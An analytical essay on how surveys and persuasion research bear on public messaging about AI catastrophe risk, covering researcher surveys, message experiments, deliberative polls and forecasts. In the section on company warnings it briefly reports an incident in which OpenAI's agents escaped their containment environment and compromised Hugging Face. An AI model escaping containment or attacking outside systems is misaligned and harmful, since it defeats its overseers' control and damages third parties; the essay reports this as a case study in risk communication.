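In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

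Well-known individuals disagree even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. People who publicize such estimates probably hold stronger views than the average researcher. Even so, nobody could honestly turn this range into a message like "97% of climate scientists agree."

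Some researchers object to being asked about extinction at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because he thought that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. About 14% of those invited took part, so the answers would be misleading if people with Dietterich's views were much more likely to decline. In response to doubts about the wording, the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that four versions of the question gave similar results, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. This shows that no single odd phrase produced the figure, but all four versions ask about extinction or something like it, so they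 don't address Dietterich's objection.

AI researchers seem much less preoccupied with extinction when nobody brings it up. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not." In the same survey, 54% thought that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are about equal and 9% that the risks are greater (Tech Brew, 2025). The team collected these answers in summer 2024, before the rapid progress of the past two years.

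The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry most about misinformation. But a campaigner could cite one survey to say that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of human extinction, while an opponent cites the other to say that researchers aren't worried about extinction.

Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is still far from unanimity. In the nuclear power experiment, citing a figure of 65% raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists without clearly improving their attitudes.

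### Where the experts do agree

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk the same questions in up to three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This method, called a Delphi study, is meant to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. For 18 of the 24 types of risk, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are.

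These figures look far more alarming than the forecasts of extinction, mainly because they cover less severe outcomes. "Catastrophic" here includes outcomes with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, the average estimate was about 17%, falling to 9% if governments and companies take practical precautions. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, and misalignment was among the risks that divided them most. They volunteered and rated only the risks they knew about, so most of the estimates for a given risk may have come from people who find it alarming. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers report that it did not influence the results.

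The same experts agreed much more about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus only if at least 90% of the experts came within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median. By that standard, the experts agreed for most of the risks that companies developing general-purpose AI have high responsibility. They also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high responsibility for most risks.

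Researchers agree on other practical matters. Dozens of scientists, AI developers and officials revised *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* together over several rounds. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, surveyed 350 experts, most of whom think the governance of AI is failing. But the full group split 46% to 54% on whether only a few actors will still be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035.

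In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. That is a large number of insiders, but it doesn't show what percentage of employees signed or how many declined. Opponents can collect signatures too, as they did for the petition against the climate consensus.

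A consensus message about responsibility or safety tools would be true, but it might correct few misperceptions. These messages change perceived consensus most when people badly underestimate how much experts agree, as Czechs did with their doctors. Nine in ten Americans already call guardrails for AI important, so many may assume experts think so too.

The closest thing to a consensus message about catastrophe is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters agreed with the sentence in a poll that July, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Neither poll compared people who knew who had signed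 with people who didn't, so neither can show whether the signatures persuaded anyone.

### Telling people that experts disagree

An honest message about AI catastrophe would have to describe disagreement among experts, which can weaken a belief that rests on expert agreement. When van der Linden and colleagues showed people a petition claiming that scientists disagree about climate change, it canceled most of the effect of telling them that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing it. This result may not apply to AI, because the petition was misleading and contradicted a message people had just read. An accurate account of the range of views among AI researchers would reach many people who have no idea what researchers think.

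Some people who read that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% would probably become less worried. The 27% of voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are far more worried than that researcher. If readers moved halfway from their own estimate to 5%, someone at 60% would drop to 32.5%, and someone at 1% would rise to 3%. If Democrats averaged 30% and Republicans 20%, they would end at 17.5% and 12.5%. The gap would fall from 10 points to 5 because both parties had become less concerned.

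The result also depends on which accurate statistic people read. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would lower their estimate after reading the researchers' median but raise it after reading their mean of 16.2%. A campaigner could quote either one without lying. With climate change, by contrast, every fair summary of scientists' agreement supports the same conclusion.

### Messages and messengers

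Messengers from the audience's own side can help when that side distrusts the usual experts and the speaker appears to have something to lose. A survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025 found that AI itself was not a polarized issue, but that the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). A campaign that relied on scientists could therefore bring this partisan gap into a debate that has so far mostly avoided it.

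Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and the messenger in a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy and helps to monitor the environment, while others read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries. Half of each group read the text as a scientist's findings and half as a news report on scientists' findings. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

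| Effect in points, compared with the control group | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI is good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text lowered the environmental rating by about 15% of the scale, five times the effect of the most persuasive climate message in the registered report. Most people had probably never thought much about the subject. After reading any of the texts, participants also rated their own knowledge of it about 4 to 5 points lower out of 100, as people might when they discover that an issue is more complicated than they assumed. The effects on support for regulation were much smaller, and neither is quite significant in an ordinary two-tailed test.

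The messenger made little difference to the environmental rating. The positive text moved it by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news, and the negative text moved it by 28.4 and 30.4. But this was a weak test of messengers, because both versions relied on the authority of scientists, and neither speaker had a party affiliation or risked anything by speaking. We can learn little from the results about what would happen if a Republican senator warned Republicans about AI. They are also averages for the whole sample, so we can't tell from them whether the parties moved closer together.

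The text about energy also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, though it didn't mention catastrophe. Concern about AI may spread from one problem to another, as some campaigners hope. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the five-country survey that much of the argument relies on.

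Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Within the jobs and children themes, plain statements of risk did better than appeals to consensus.

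Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is probably reliable. But it only compares the themes with each other, and all six could persuade people or none could. There was no control group, and nobody measured beliefs before or after. Participants chose what they found most compelling as a reason to act, which doesn't show whether a warning about extinction makes people think extinction is more likely. The ranking is still useful evidence about which messages people would stop to read.

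Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaign that used them would reach Republicans through a concern they already have, much as the military speaker in the Yale climate ads did. But as with moral reframing, a theme's appeal to one party doesn't show that it would change that party's views more.

### When the companies give the warning

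Among people who warn about AI, those who build it most clearly argue against their own interests, as executives did when they called for a slowdown in September 2026. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In theory, these warnings should persuade people for the same reason as a Republican's warning about the climate.

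Before those statements, the research firm Engagious tested a similar argument in focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, held in July and August. Participants rated a script continuously as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, although Musk had campaigned for Trump. Broadcasting such a message would probably widen the gap between the parties.

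For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real event. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused part of its development work (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable effect on how plausible participants found catastrophic risks, including in the groups that had been hardest to convince.

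This is a promising result from a weak design. Engagious had no control group, and its summary includes no sponsor or numbers. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. An experiment could easily test the idea by randomly assigning people to read about the incident, the executives' warnings or neither.

In both rounds, participants supported specific rules, such as government testing and a way to shut systems down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these rules to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men objected that China would not restrain itself, and most of them favored a binding international agreement. The Trump administration makes the same objection, which gives Republicans a party cue against slowing AI development, however dangerous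 they think it is.

### Deliberating about AI

Deliberative polls need balanced briefings and experts who disagree, and many AI experts disagree about the risk. Organizers would also be less open to the complaint made about the 2021 climate poll, that its briefing treated the main question as settled. But they would have to decide what balance means when experts' estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. A panel of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are near the two extremes, would be balanced in a sense. It would leave out the typical researcher, though, who gives a low probability but takes it seriously.

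James Fishkin's team has already held polls on AI, but neither of the two in late 2025 was about catastrophe. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October event with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273, plus a smaller sample from Colorado. Participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas like hiring, housing and health care.

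A poll of that size could detect only a large change in the partisan gap on any single question. Suppose the participants and the controls were each split evenly between the parties, and the changes in their answers on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard error of the change in the gap would be about 0.46 points, so the poll could reliably detect only changes of about 1.3 points or more. In Dallas, the average gap on the climate proposals fell by 0.4 points.

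The second event, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if users had to approve each action before it became final. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* gives no results by party. The lab worked with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, which develop or use such agents. Outside academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing for balance, but participants in a forum on how to deploy agents are unlikely to spend much time on whether to build them.

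Surveys suggest that the parties already agree on many of the rules such an event would discuss, which leaves deliberation almost no gap to narrow on those questions. In July 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found majorities of both parties in favor of every AI proposal it asked about, including an international treaty against weapons that fire on their own (*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). CISSM, a security studies center at the same university, reported that 83% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats wanted to ban deepfakes from campaign advertisements.

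### An evening at Harvard

The most direct test of discussion about AI catastrophe took place at a public book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

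The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
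|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These figures can't show how the American public would respond. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was already three times that of the AI researchers. There was no control group, so some people may have raised their answers because they were asked the same questions again after a speaker had argued for a high number. Soares, whose book was the subject of the event, coauthored the study.

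The pattern by familiarity is more informative, because it suggests that the talk created a divide. Beforehand, people who knew the arguments well and people who hardly knew them gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers' average had risen by 12 points and the self-described experts' had fallen by 4. The experts' drop is very uncertain, because only two of the ten changed their answers. But the smaller shift among people who already knew a great deal is based on 32 people, and it makes sense, since they had heard the case before. A campaign that reached both newcomers and informed people might divide them in the same way.

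The survey didn't ask about political party. A Harvard audience for this book probably contained too few Republicans to compare anyway.

### Asking a chatbot for the odds

Chatbots have few settled facts to offer about AI catastrophe, but people will ask them about it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Their typical answer was about 10%, twice the median researcher's estimate and well below the researchers' mean.

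If millions of people adopted that figure, Democrats and Republicans would converge, as would skeptics and worriers, but they would have little reason to be confident in it. The 241 models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is closer to one judgment repeated many times than to 241 independent ones. It could reflect what people write about AI risk as much as evidence about the risk itself.

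### Bets that pay in time

A bet on extinction can't pay the winner, so useful bets about AI have to concern earlier events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about several such events.

One forecasting question was whether the United States, Britain or the European Union will block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On June 12 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the models were already public. The outcome would also be weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because a person worried about AI might expect governments to act out of necessity, while a doubtful person might expect them to act out of panic.

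Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked every year. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and the same growth would bring them to about $27 billion in 2026, so one year's total is weak evidence about AI. The forecasts for 2031, $46 billion and $70 billion, would be easier to tell apart.

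Questions about what AI can do have resolved fastest. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the Institute's experts in 2025 gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally should now be 73% confident in the more optimistic one (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30)).

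That barely changes the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose, crudely, that progress will be rapid if the first group is right and slow if the second is. With the panel's median estimates of catastrophe by 2100, 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow, the observer's own estimate would rise from 6% to about 8%. People who worry a great deal have also forecast progress well. Epoch AI describes forecasters whose median predictions about AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate a year later, and three-quarters of them gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Their record is a good reason to trust them about benchmarks, but it doesn't test their estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

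Experts and the public disagree more about the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, which the median expert put at 62% and the public at 35%. A bet on it would be worth making, but it might not be settled for 24 years.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers judge climate messages partly by whether they move people toward what scientists have established. If a message persuades people that humans are warming the planet, and skeptics shift the most, polarization falls because beliefs have become more accurate. Nobody knows how large the risk of an AI catastrophe is, so a drop in polarization over it would not by itself show that anyone was closer to the truth.

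Suppose one group puts the risk at 2%, another puts it at 20%, and the best possible estimate, if anyone could know it, is 20%. If both groups settle on 11%, the first group's estimate gets 9 points closer to the best one and the second group's gets 9 points further away. If both settle on 2%, the gap between them also closes, but both are wrong by 18 points.

Moving both groups to the midpoint between them does reduce their average squared error, wherever the best estimate lies. That average is (m − t)² + (d/2)², where m is the midpoint, d is the distance between the groups and t is the best estimate, and moving to the midpoint removes the second term. In the example, the average squared error falls from 162 to 81, but it would rise to 324 if both groups moved to 2%. This measure treats equal errors in either direction as equally bad, which is doubtful when underestimating the risk means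 being unprepared for a catastrophe.

Persuasive messages, however, move people in whichever direction the author has chosen rather than to the midpoint. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, one text persuaded people that AI helps the environment, and another persuaded people that it does harm. The Harvard audience moved further from the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, so they became less accurate if that researcher is right and more accurate if Soares is.

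Some questions about AI have known answers, and on those a campaign can aim for accuracy, as climate communicators do. For example, it is documented how widely researchers disagree and what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Correcting a mistake about either would be an improvement, whether it made people more or less worried. But what the incident implies about future systems is still disputed, and a vivid story can lead people to infer more than a single case supports.
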